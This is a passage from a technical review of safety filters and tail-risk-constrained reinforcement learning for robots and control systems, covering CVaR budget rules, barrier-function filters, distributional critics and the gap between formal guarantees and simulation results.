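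In one test, the quadrotor began in mid-air with an untrained controller and learned to fly without crashing. In another, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not include. Their filter also takes over when new measurements cast doubt on the model near the current state. This check made the quadrotor retreat from the airflow, which could otherwise drive it into the ground.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes three main types of filter. Some look up a safe set computed on a grid by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. This method gives nearly the largest possible set but is impractical with many state variables. Others use a control barrier function, a formula for the safety margin with a limit on how fast the margin may shrink. These filters need little computation to run, but they usually cover only part of the safe set, and a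 suitable formula is hard to find for nonlinear systems. Predictive filters search at every step for a backup plan that starts with the proposed action and ends in a small region from which a simple controller can keep the system safe, so they don't need a large stored set.

### Filtering without losing performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not make a learned controller perform worse, as many researchers have assumed it does, if the controller trains with the filter in place.

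They treat the filter as part of the environment. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest safe set. The actions that reach the system therefore form a policy that never fails, whatever the learner proposes. Conversely, any policy that never fails passes through the filter unchanged. The learner can therefore choose among exactly the policies that never fail, and the best of them earns the same reward with or without the filter. The filtered environment is an ordinary environment with different dynamics, so learning algorithms that converge in ordinary environments also converge in this one.

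The theorem has demanding conditions. The designer needs a perfect filter, which requires the largest safe set, and that set must not be empty. Every run has to start inside it. The dynamics and rewards must not change over time, and the rewards must be bounded. Failure must also have probability exactly zero, which rules out systems with unbounded Gaussian noise, such as the two heated rooms that Abate and colleagues studied. The theorem compares the filtered controller with the best policy that never fails, so a controller that may take risks could still collect more reward.

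Adding a filter after training can give worse results than training with it. A controller that has learned to take a short cut close to an obstacle may keep proposing it while the filter keeps blocking it, so the system moves back and forth at the edge of the safe set. If the controller trains with the filter, it can learn that the short cut is blocked and take another route.

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of tasks. In one task the car drove to a goal among pillars, and in the other it circled as fast as possible inside a square wall. The tasks have more than 40 observation variables, far too many for a grid, so they used reinforcement learning to approximate the safe set and a fallback policy. A filter that relied directly on the approximate set let some violations through, but fewer than either of the two methods without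 a filter. A second filter simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback policy and allowed the action only if the car could then reach a safe stop. It had no violations in five training runs per task. Controllers trained behind either filter performed at least as well as the unfiltered ones.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network as the safety filter for a humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom. They apply the theorem of Oh and colleagues to an ideal version of the filter, but note that the theorem does not guarantee the safety of the trained filter, which only approximates the ideal one. In a simulated task of walking near a person, the robot with the filter had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without a filter.

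FAITH resembles a risk-sensitive safe set in that it scores each run by its peak harm, the counterpart of the maximum violation G. When no action can avoid harm, the filter minimizes the predicted peak. After a hard push, for example, the robot gives up its balance and falls away from the person. But the theory behind FAITH assumes deterministic dynamics, so a policy has only one possible outcome from each starting state and no tail of outcomes to average over.

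### Why the rule fails for CVaR

Replacing the worst-case set with the risk-sensitive safe set S(α, r) while keeping the same rule can fail, as the storm tree shows with α = 0.6. In that example, there is a 50% chance of a storm, which has a cost of 10. Otherwise the weather is mild, and the choice is between a certain cost of 4 and a gamble with a 20% chance of a cost of 9.

With r = 9, the start is in the safe set because the sure cost gives a CVaR of exactly 9.0. A storm makes a cost of 10 certain, so the CVaR is then 10 at every α and the storm state is outside the set. A filter that requires every next state to be in the set would therefore reject every action at the start, even though the start is safe. If the weather is mild, the filter makes the opposite mistake. It allows the gamble because the gamble's CVaR from that point is 3, but this raises the CVaR measured from the start to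 9.83, which is above r.

The worst-case set avoids this problem because its value is a maximum over disturbances. If the worst violation from the present state is at most r under the best control, it is also at most r from every state that can come next. Fisac and colleagues prove that this holds for their whole family of stricter safe sets, one for each safety margin. By contrast, a tail average of 9 can include outcomes of 10 if milder outcomes balance them.

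The CVaR from the start can be too high even if every possible next state is in the set. Suppose the storm costs only 4 and r is also 4. The storm state has a CVaR of 4 and the gamble has a CVaR of 3, so both meet the limit. But the worst 60% of all runs consists of the 10% in which the gamble costs 9 and the 50% with a storm, so the CVaR from the start is (0.1 × 9 + 0.5 × 4)/0.6 = 4.83, which is above the limit. Checking the next states against S(α, r) can therefore block safe plans and allow unsafe ones.

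### A budget for the expected excess

The exact recursion of Chapman, Fauß and Smith leads to a rule that works. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula takes a minimum over s, so for any choice of s, the CVaR is at most r whenever the expected excess of G over s is at most α(r − s). The filter can treat this amount as a budget. For each time t, physical state x and running maximum z, the recursion has already computed J^s_t(x, z), the lowest expected excess that any policy can still achieve. Before the run, the designer picks an s for which this lowest excess fits the starting budget. Such an s exists for every starting state in S(α, r). With a current budget of b, the filter then works as follows:

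1. For the proposed control, look up J^s_{t+1} for every possible next state and running maximum, and average these values over the disturbances.
2. If the average is at most b, apply the proposed control. Otherwise apply the control with the lowest average.
3. Give every possible outcome its own budget, which must be at least that outcome's J^s_{t+1}. The average of these budgets may not exceed b.
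4. Observe the outcome and continue with its budget.

The fallback control always passes the test, because the budget is never smaller than the lowest achievable excess. At the end of the run no decisions remain, so J^s_N is the actual excess, and the budget is at least that large. Since the average budget never increases, the expected excess over the whole run is at most α(r − s), and the CVaR of G is at most r. The set of combinations of time, state, running maximum and budget that satisfy J^s_t(x, z) ≤ b is therefore invariant, although S(α, r) alone is not.

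In the storm tree with s = 4, a storm has an excess of 6, the sure cost has none, and the gamble has an expected excess of 1.

| | r = 9 | r = 9.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget, 0.6 × (r − 4) | 3 | 3.54 |
| Budget needed after a storm | 6 | 6 |
| Largest budget left for mild weather | 0 | 1.08 |
| Gamble, which needs a budget of 1 | Blocked | Allowed |

The storm has probability 0.5, so its budget of 6 uses 3 of the starting budget. With r = 9, nothing remains, and the filter requires the sure cost. With r = 9.9, the remaining 0.54 can go to the mild branch, where it provides a budget of 0.54/0.5 = 1.08, and the filter allows the gamble. Both decisions are correct because the gamble's CVaR from the start is 9.83, which is above 9 but below 9.9.

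How the filter divides any spare budget affects the learned controller's freedom but not safety. Suppose that with r = 9.9 the filter gives each branch 0.54 of spare budget. The storm branch involves no decision, so its share is wasted, and the mild branch gets too little to allow the gamble. Under this equal division, the filter would block the gamble unless r were at least 10.67, even though no run can have a cost above 10.

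The choice of s also affects whether the filter can start. With r = 9.5 and s = 2, the starting budget is 4.5, but the lowest expected excess under any policy is 4.7, so the filter can't start even though the starting state is safe. With s = 4, the budget is 3.3 and the lowest expected excess is 3, so the filter works.

For a fixed s, the argument of Oh and colleagues also applies here if the learner may choose how to divide the budget among outcomes. Suppose a deterministic policy has an expected excess of at most α(r − s). If each outcome is allotted the policy's expected excess from that point on, all the policy's actions pass the test. The filter therefore excludes no such policy. The designer would still have to try several values of s to find the best controller with a CVaR of at most r.

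The definition of the safe set builds precommitment into the filter, so with r = 9 it blocks the gamble even after the weather has turned out mild. An operator who finds this unreasonable is objecting to a limit on the CVaR measured from the start.

The budget adds little computation, since the filter only compares it with values already in the recursion's table. For systems too large for such a table, the designer could replace the lowest achievable expected excess with the expected excess under a known fallback policy. The proof still works, because the fallback policy's control always fits the budget. However, the filter would intervene more often than necessary, and it would need a reliable upper estimate of the fallback policy's excess.

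Several published shields, as safety filters are called in reinforcement learning, use budgets in a similar way. *ProSh* (2025) pairs every state with a budget for the expected discounted cost. The average budget after a step must approximately equal the present one, and some policy must be able to keep approximately within each budget. These conditions are nearly the same as the excess rule's, but they limit an ordinary expected cost. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield also chooses budgets for the possible next states, and *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) stores the remaining safety budget as part of the state. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an action's predicted future cost with the remaining budget. Because learned models make the prediction, this shield makes costly actions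 less likely instead of forbidding them.

Filters for learned controllers that use tail risk place a condition on each step. Nobody seems to have published a filter that uses the excess rule or the set S(α, r) itself.

### A tail condition at every step

In 2022, Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames, in *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty*, combined control barrier functions with CVaR. They cite the 2019 work of Chapman and colleagues as a way to estimate safe starting states, but their own method needs no recursion over the whole run. It uses a safety margin h(x), which is zero or more inside K and negative outside. For a constant c between 0 and 1, the filter looks for the control closest to the proposed one that satisfies

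average of h(x(t+1)) over the worst fraction α of outcomes ≥ c · h(x(t)).

If the water in a pond is 3 ft below the rim, then with α = 0.05 and c = 0.5, it must average at least 1.5 ft below the rim over the worst 5% of possible outcomes at the next step.

The guarantee requires every state to have a control that satisfies the condition, and this requirement can easily fail. In the two-step toy pond, even with the valve open, the water rises by 1 ft with probability 10% and by 5 ft with probability 1%, so the average rise over the worst 5% of outcomes is 1.8 ft. At 3 ft, the margin is 2 ft and the average margin over the worst 5% of next steps is 0.2 ft, which just satisfies the condition with c = 0.1. But the water may then rise to 4 ft, where the margin is 1 ft and the average over the worst 5% of next steps is −0.8 ft, so no valve setting can satisfy the condition there.

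Singletary and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated cart that carries a pole and must not roll past a given point. The margin depended on the cart's position and speed. Without a filter, the controller drove the cart past the limit. With a filter based on the mean, random disturbances still often pushed it past. With CVaR at α = 0.01, the cart stayed within the limit for the whole run, though one successful run is weak evidence about the worst 1% of outcomes. The filter took about 0.7 milliseconds per decision on a laptop, which is fast enough for many robots.

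### From one step to a whole run

If the average margin over the worst fraction α of next steps is at least zero, the chance of leaving K in that step is at most α. If this holds at every step, the chance of staying in K for N steps is at least (1 − α)^N, the same kind of bound that Samuelson and Yang's step-by-step sets give. With the cart test's α of 0.01, the bound guarantees only a 37% chance of staying in K for 100 steps.

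Singletary and colleagues prove that the nested CVaR of the margin is never negative. A nested CVaR isn't always stricter than an ordinary CVaR at the same α. In the storm tree, for example, the plan with the gamble has a nested value of 8.83, while its CVaR from the start is 9.83.

A designer can get a stronger guarantee by dividing a total risk allowance among the steps. *RECREG* (2026) proves that, for a shield with a safe fallback policy, the whole run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε if the risks allowed at each step add up to at most ε. A 5% limit divided evenly over 48 steps allows about 0.1% per step. For an endless run, the allowances have to shrink towards zero.

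Limits at each step also imply something about severity. Suppose the violation measure never goes below zero, the run starts inside K, and at every step the CVaR of the next violation is at most δ, given everything that has happened so far. Violations larger than δ can then contribute at most αδ to the expected violation at any one step, because otherwise their contribution alone would push that step's CVaR above δ. The excess of G over δ is no larger than the sum of the excesses at the separate steps, so its expected value over N steps is at most Nαδ. Setting s = δ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives

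CVaR_α(G) ≤ δ + Nαδ/α = (N + 1)δ.

This bound is nearly tight. Suppose a pond has an independent 0.1% chance of a 1 ft overflow at each of 48 steps, and α is 0.05. The CVaR at every step is 0.02 ft, so the bound for the whole run is 0.98 ft. At least one overflow occurs in 4.7% of runs, so the true CVaR of G is 0.94 ft.

A designer who relies on limits at each step would therefore need δ to be about 0.01 ft, or an eighth of an inch, to guarantee a CVaR of at most 0.5 ft over 48 steps. The bound also requires a violation measure clipped at zero, so it does not apply to a condition on the margin h, which is positive inside K.

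### An exponential condition for several robots

Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, replace CVaR with the exponential criterion R_λ from the 1970s. Their filter is for groups of robots that know one another's positions but must choose their actions separately. The condition is

−R_λ( −h(x(t+1)) ) ≥ c · h(x(t)) + ε,

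where ε is an extra safety allowance. The margin h is a threshold ξ minus the expected future cost of unsafe states under a known policy, which a neural network estimates.

Each robot first looks for an action that satisfies the condition whatever the others do. If it finds none, it stays close to the known safe policy. If any robot finds such an action, the whole group satisfies the condition for that step. If none does, they all fall back on the safe policy.

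Lederer and colleagues prove that the chance of leaving the safe region in one step is at most e^(−λε). The guarantee for a whole run is again a product over the steps, so it depends heavily on ε. In their experiments they set ε to zero, which makes the bound for each later step equal to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for runs of two or more steps.

A positive ε would not have helped much with the other settings of their first experiment, λ = 1 and ξ = 5. The margin can't exceed ξ, so ε can't exceed 5, and the bound on the risk per step can't fall below e^(−5), or 0.7%. Over 100 steps, the guaranteed probability of staying safe would be at most 51%. A larger λ would give a stronger bound but make the condition harder to satisfy.

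The simulation results are better than the theorem suggests. In the first experiment, two robots pulled a shared mass towards a target close to a position limit. They overshot and often broke the limit without the filter, but slowed down and mostly stayed within it when the filter was on. In the second, groups of two to four robots had to move towards the same point without colliding, and violations became rarer as λ increased. Raising λ hardly affected how well groups of two and three reached the target. The second experiment averaged only ten runs per setting, and the filter estimated its exponential average from sets of five random samples. An outcome with a 1% probability is missing from 95% of such sets, even though the exponential is supposed to give rare and severe outcomes extra weight.

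### Learning how much risk to allow

A fixed risk level can leave a robot in a dense crowd with no permitted action. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the level during the run. The learned policy proposes a movement, chooses a risk level for each nearby obstacle, and sets an extra safety distance. An optimization step then finds the movement closest to the proposed one that satisfies a CVaR condition for each of the three nearest obstacles. Training takes this correction into account, so the policy learns how its choices affect the robot's actual movement.

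The condition concerns the rate at which the margin shrinks. Let H be the margin's rate of change plus a constant times the margin itself. H is uncertain because the obstacles move unpredictably, and its average over the worst fraction α of outcomes must be at least zero. If H has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the condition becomes

μ − k(α) · σ ≥ 0,

where k is 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 2.06 at α = 0.05. Each obstacle may go straight on or swerve left or right, and Wang and colleagues impose the condition separately for each possibility. This keeps the optimization fast, since every condition is linear in the robot's control.

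They tested the method in a simulated 12 m square with 20 moving obstacles, over 500 runs. The comparison included BarrierNet, which also trains through a barrier condition but assumes the obstacles move predictably.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| DiffCVaR | 97.0% | 2.6% |
| BarrierNet | 83.2% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, filter added afterwards | 65.0% | 35.0% |
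| Reinforcement learning alone | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| CVaR barrier with a fixed risk level, no learning | 54.6% | 45.4% |

With 30 obstacles, more than in training, DiffCVaR still reached the goal in 88.2% of runs and collided in 7.8%.

The formal guarantee is far weaker than these results. The risk levels for the obstacles add up to 0.5 at each 0.1-second step, and successful runs in this comparison averaged 6.9 seconds, or 69 steps. The simplest bound therefore guarantees safety over the whole run with a probability of only 0.5^69, which is practically zero. Wang and colleagues also prove a sharper bound, which uses the Gaussian shape and puts the risk per step at about 0.2, but over 69 steps it guarantees a probability of only about two in ten million. For the simple bound to guarantee 97%, the risk levels could add up to at most 0.044% per step.

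The controller in the simulations also departs from the theorem's assumptions by relaxing the conditions whenever no movement satisfies all of them. This happens when fast obstacles close in, which is when a guarantee would matter most. The simulator also gives the filter the parameters of the obstacles' random motion, which a real robot would have to estimate.

Further tests removed parts of the method one at a time. Reinforcement learning with the same crowd representation but no safety layer reached the goal in 80.4% of runs, so much of the method's lead over the 58.2% in the table probably comes from that representation. Adding a safety layer with a fixed risk level and a fixed safety distance raised the success rate to 84.8%. Learning the risk level alone brought it to 85.4%, learning the safety distance alone to 92.0%, and learning both to 97.0%. Adjusting the CVaR level alone therefore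 made little difference, and the larger gain came from learning when to keep further away from obstacles.

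## Training controllers to limit tail risk, 2015 to 2026

A safety filter corrects a controller's actions one at a time. Designers can also build the tail limit into training, so the controller learns to avoid the worst outcomes. In reinforcement learning, a program controls a system, usually a simulated one, and receives a reward or a cost after each action. Over many runs, it adjusts its policy to collect more reward or less cost.

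The policy is usually a neural network, so the approach can handle robots with far too many state variables for a grid. However, it loses most of the guarantees of the exact calculation.

### A price on tail risk

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed some of the first training algorithms with a CVaR limit. (Their method doesn't use the faulty risk-level recursion, which comes from a different 2015 paper by Chow.) Let θ be the policy's adjustable parameters, C the total cost of doing the task, and Y the total safety cost of a run. In the notation used here, the problem is to

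minimise E[C] over θ, subject to CVaR_α(Y) ≤ r.

Chow and colleagues replace CVaR with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula and put a price λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, on exceeding the limit:

L(θ, s, λ) = E[C] + λ · ( s + E[max(Y − s, 0)]/α − r ).

The program adjusts θ and s to lower L, and λ to raise it. After each batch of simulated runs it makes three updates, where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are small step sizes and p is the fraction of runs with Y ≥ s:

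- s ← s − a₁ · λ · (1 − p/α)
- θ ← θ − a₂ · average of [ ∇ log P_θ(run) · ( C + λ · max(Y − s, 0)/α ) ]
- λ ← λ + a₃ · ( s + average of max(Y − s, 0)/α − r ), but never below zero

Moving θ in the direction ∇ log P_θ(run) makes that run more likely, so the second update makes the policy less likely to repeat the actions taken in high-cost runs.

Pond A illustrates these updates. It overflows by 0.2 ft in five of 100 storms, by 1 ft in four and by 6 ft in one. Suppose α is 0.05, r is 1.5 ft and a batch contains each storm once. At s = 0.1, 10% of the runs exceed s, so 1 − p/α is −1 and s rises. At s = 2, only 1% exceed it, so s falls. At s = 0.5, exactly 5% exceed it, so s doesn't change. The estimated CVaR is then 2.0 ft, 0.5 ft over the limit, so λ rises until the policy meets the limit.

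Chow and colleagues let the auxiliary variable s change fastest and the multiplier λ slowest, and prove that the policy converges to a local optimum, so no small change would improve it but a very different policy might be better. The policy may break the limit at any time during training. They tested their algorithms on a stopping problem and on personalised advertising. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, a 2025 successor, also learns an auxiliary variable and a multiplier, and its experiments include simulated robots that must limit their speed.

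The updates use only one safety number per run, so the maximum violation G could replace the total Y. As with the simulated tank policies, a trained policy that meets the limit would show that its starting state is in S(α, r), but a failure would not show that the state is unsafe. The policy would need to observe the running maximum to make the best decisions.

### Learning from a few bad runs

In the pond A batch with s = 0.5, the safety part of the second update gives the 6 ft run a weight of 110λ, each 1 ft run a weight of 10λ, and the other 95 runs no weight. Only five of the 100 simulated runs therefore provide information about the tail, and at α = 0.01 only one would.

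*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) reports that the gradient can also vanish when costs take discrete values. Suppose a pond overflows by exactly 1 ft in 20% of storms. Every run in the worst 5% has a cost of 1 ft, so s settles near 1 and almost no run exceeds it. A valve rule that halved the frequency of overflows would leave the CVaR at 1 ft, so the program has no signal to improve the rule until overflows occur in fewer than 5% of storms.

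*Return Capping* (2025) keeps all the runs. In terms of costs, the method counts every cost below s as s and minimises the average of max(Y, s). This is the total-cost counterpart of the final high-water mark in the exact method. In the pond A batch, 95 runs now score 0.5, slightly better than the average of 0.575, so a program that compares each run with the average makes their actions a little more likely. The method can also fix the vanishing gradient. If the best valve rule causes overflows in fewer than 5% of storms, its VaR is zero, and with s = 0 every reduction in overflow frequency lowers the average.

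The capped problem has the same best policy as the CVaR problem if s equals the VaR of that best policy. The designer doesn't know this value in advance and has to estimate it during training.

Other remedies change how the program estimates the tail. Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, learn a tail value with a recursion like the one for expected cost, which makes policy evaluation less noisy. Muni and colleagues spread the final cost over the steps that cause it. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, as Arsenault and colleagues did, to fit a curve to the largest losses, and trains a neural network on the fitted tail. Its main application is financial hedging. A fitted curve can extend beyond the worst run in the sample, but the result then depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

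### Critics that predict a distribution

Many algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the future cost of each action in each state. With a critic, the program can update the policy after every step instead of waiting for the end of a run. An ordinary critic predicts only the mean cost, which is not enough to limit tail risk. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) trained a critic to predict the distribution of future cost and computed CVaR from it.

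Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, applied this idea to safety costs. Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, predicts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the future safety cost and treats the distribution as Gaussian, so that

CVaR_α ≈ μ + k(α) · σ,

where k is the same Gaussian factor as in DiffCVaR and equals 1.75 at α = 0.1. The price on safety rises when this estimate exceeds the limit.

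In the main test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal near a hazard. Each step inside the hazard incurred a cost of 1, and the cost limit was 15. The table shows results from 300 test runs per method.

| Method | Mean cost | CVaR of cost at α = 0.1 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Limit on the mean | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
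| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

Limiting the mean cost lowered it, but raised the cost of the worst tenth of runs to two and a half times what it was with no limit. Each method had only three training runs, so a single bad one could account for much of this increase. WCSAC at α = 0.1 was the only method that brought the cost of the worst tenth below 15, and it collected the least reward.

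The Gaussian assumption fits these costs poorly. For WCSAC at α = 0.1, the worst tenth of runs has an average cost of 14.3 and so contributes 1.43 to the mean over all runs. That is practically the whole mean, so the other runs cost almost nothing. Suppose, for example, that a run costs 100 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise, which gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9.95. At α = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives a tail average of 18.5 instead of the true 10, which is cautious. At α = 0.01, it underestimates the tail average, giving 27.5 instead of 100.

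A larger factor would be safe for every distribution:

CVaR_α(Y) ≤ μ + σ · √((1 − α)/α).

This follows from the reweighting formula, because an adversary's density ξ has a standard deviation of at most √((1 − α)/α). In the example, the bound is exactly 100 at α = 0.01, but at α = 0.1 it is 31, which is very conservative. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits VaR with Cantelli's inequality, which contains the same factor. It reports that its estimates stay stable when the permitted probability of violation is small, while direct estimates of CVaR do not.

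Newer critics predict a set of quantiles instead of a Gaussian. Each quantile is the cost level that a given fraction of runs stay below. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) combines a quantile critic with a penalty weight that depends on the CVaR of recent complete runs, so errors in the critic don't affect the weight directly. The method had the lowest mean cost in seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On a task with a four-legged robot and a speed limit, its mean cost was 3.6, compared with 10.6 for WCSAC, and it earned more reward. Mean costs don't show whether the tail improved.

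Applying the same α to the future cost at every state leads to the wrong choice in the storm tree, whatever shape the critic predicts. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) adds a record of accumulated cost to the state, because a critic that receives only the physical state can't distinguish between runs that reach the same state with different accumulated costs.

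### Critics that predict the peak

The critics described so far predict a total cost. In 2019 Fisac and colleagues adapted reinforcement learning to the maximum violation used in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Like the infinite-time recursion of Wei and colleagues, the worst-case recursion, V(x) = max{ g(x), min over u of V(f(x, u)) } for a system without disturbances, has wrong solutions, including any constant larger than every value of g. Their version, which *λ-Reachability* (2026) sets out for a fixed policy, adds a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

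V(x) = (1 − γ) · g(x) + γ · max{ g(x), min over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

Each exact update now multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the recursion has only one solution. As γ approaches 1, this solution approaches the true maximum violation.

For any γ below 1, the discounted value gives too little weight to distant violations. Suppose the water in a pond will stay 1 ft below the rim for k steps and then be 1 ft over it forever, whatever the operator does. The true maximum violation is 1 ft, but the discounted value is −1 + 2γ^k. With γ = 0.99, this is negative once k reaches 69, so the set of states with V(x) ≤ 0 includes states from which the pond is certain to overflow.

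*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted recursion that preserves the set's boundary. The boundaries it computes agree closely with those from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The recursion removes the error from discounting, but not the error from approximating the solution with a network.

Random disturbances cause another difficulty. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the recursion

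V(x) = (1 − γ) · g(x) + γ · max{ g(x), E[V(next state)] }

for a fixed policy, and notes that it matches the original peak limit in the deterministic case. In the earlier example with a present violation of 5 and a later peak that is equally likely to be 0 or 10, it gives 5 instead of 7.5, so it understates even the mean of the peak, before any question of its tail arises.

### The tail of the peak

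A critic can avoid this error by taking the maximum separately for each quantile. In the example, the later peaks of 0 and 10 become overall peaks of 5 and 10, which average 7.5. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) trains a critic this way. It first trains a safety policy in simulation, then trains a second policy to reach targets. Control switches to the safety policy when the critics' average prediction for the worst 10% of cases is too bad.

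They tested the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated drone. Leaving the permitted range of positions or angles counted as a mistake and ended the run, so the critic didn't need to track a running maximum. During the second phase, the cart made at most 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps and the drone at most seven in a million, and some training runs had none. A standard learner without safety measures made far more mistakes but reached about 98% of the cart's targets, compared with 70% for the safer method. On the drone, the two methods reached almost the same share of targets.

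Switching to the safety policy based only on the peak critic's predictions gave catastrophic results in preliminary tests, so Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues added a critic that predicts how many steps that policy needs to return to a comfortable region. All the cart's mistakes in the main setting happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch came too late. Before a typical failure, the critics' predictions disagreed widely, probably because training had rarely covered those states. One of the cart's four safety policies led to no mistakes in any of its three runs, while the worst led to more than 25 in a single run.

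This method learns the distribution of a maximum violation but uses the tail average only in the switch. It trains the safety policy on the mean of the predicted peaks. No published method seems to train a neural network directly on the CVaR of G from the starting state, the quantity that the risk-sensitive safe set requires.

### Tail costs in 2026

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how well current training methods control the tail of the total cost. They used Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 per run and averaged the ten highest total costs from 100 test runs. On three navigation tasks, five standard algorithms that limit the mean cost had tail averages between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. One had a mean cost of 19, within the limit, and a tail average of 139.

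Tetteh and Fleming also tested OQ-SAC, which combines a quantile critic and a CVaR penalty with optimistic exploration. It is adapted from the method in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The table compares its tail averages with those of two standard algorithms that limit the mean.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
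| HalfCheetah (running) | 0 | 597 | 581 |
| Hopper (running) | 1.0 | 97 | 18 |
| Ant (running) | 0.9 | 6.1 | 15 |
| Walker2d (running) | 10.7 | 6.8 | 54 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 358 | 475 | 297 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | 397 | 245 | 242 |
| CarButton1 (navigation) | 468 | 331 | 419 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | 204 | 76 | 396 |

In the running tasks, a violation means exceeding a speed limit. OQ-SAC met the tail limit in every training run on these tasks except one on Walker2d. The CVaR penalty may not be the reason, because a variant that penalised the mean cost instead was also safe in every training run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks where it was tested.

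None of the three methods met the limit on any navigation task. On PointGoal1, another navigation task, Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter kinds of constraint, including one with a critic for the maximum violation and another with a quantile critic and a CVaR penalty. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero, but the tail average stayed above about 130. A robot that hardly moved would presumably avoid most hazards, so the failure suggests a problem with training rather than an impossible limit. Oh and colleagues' filter had no violations on two other Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but it could simulate each action's consequences in advance.

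Tetteh and Fleming suggest that training can limit tail risk when runs that are both safe and rewarding are common. OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in 100% of test runs on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d. On PointButton1, only 7% of runs were both safe and high in reward. They stress that this is a correlation and that all the successes were in running tasks.

Their tail average also differs from the one that defines a risk-sensitive safe set, which is computed separately for each starting state. Each navigation run starts with a new random layout of hazards, so the worst tenth of runs may come largely from difficult layouts. The same policy might meet the limit in most layouts and far exceed it in a few, and a single average over all layouts can't show which ones are safe.

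### What a learned critic certifies

A critic's output looks like the function J_α(x) from the definition of the safe set, and it is tempting to read off a safe set in the same way. Let Ĵ(x) be the critic's estimate. The set of states with Ĵ(x) ≤ r is an inner approximation only if the critic never places an unsafe state below the limit. If Ĵ is known to be at most e too low at every state, the designer can use the smaller set

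{ x : Ĵ(x) ≤ r − e },

which does lie inside S(α, r). Without such an e, the set may be too large, too small, or both in different places.

A low training error doesn't give a value for e, because training reduces the average error over the states the program visits. A critic that is exact at 99% of states and 2 ft too low at the rest has an average error of only 0.02 ft. With r = 0.5 ft, that critic can admit a state whose tail average is 2.5 ft. Optimising the policy may make this problem worse, since the program searches for actions with a low predicted cost, and some predictions are low only because the critic is wrong.

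Keswani and colleagues prove that a quantile critic's error in the CVaR is at most δ/√α, where δ is the root-mean-square error of its predicted quantiles for a given state and action. This bound can't be improved in general. For example, a critic that is exact except for an error of 10 in the worst 1% of outcomes has δ = 1, and at α = 0.01 both the bound and the actual CVaR error are 10. But computing δ requires the true distribution, which is unknown in real applications, and their algorithm adds no safety margin when it compares the CVaR with the limit.

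Reachability critics have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues call the critic in FAITH, their filter for humanoid robots, a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate because of discounting and approximation errors. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) points out that discounting alone prevents a learned critic from meeting the formal definition of a safety filter.

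One response is to verify the trained policy instead of the critic. The 2026 navigation method that tracks accumulated cost trains a policy with a CVaR limit, then applies POLAR, a reachability analysis tool, to that policy, assuming that errors in the robot's observations stay within fixed bounds. This checks the policy against bounded errors, so it doesn't certify a tail average. A designer can estimate that average, the CVaR of G, by simulation, as in the two-tank tests. The estimate doesn't depend on the network's unknown error, but it has sampling error and depends on the simulator's model of the disturbances.

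## Errors in the disturbance model and in estimates of the tail

CVaR is computed from a model of the disturbances, so if real storms are worse than the modelled ones, a starting state can meet its CVaR limit and still be unsafe, even when the calculation is exact. This is probably the most serious objection to risk-sensitive safe sets, because the events that matter most for the tail have the least data.

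### Disturbances with a built-in maximum

In the 2019 pond, the largest runoff, 16.65 cubic feet per second, is only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Chapman and colleagues fitted the distribution to a mean, a variance and a skewness, which carry little information about extremes. The largest value has a probability of 12%, so for a single five-minute step, the worst 0.1% of outcomes have the same runoff as the worst 12%.

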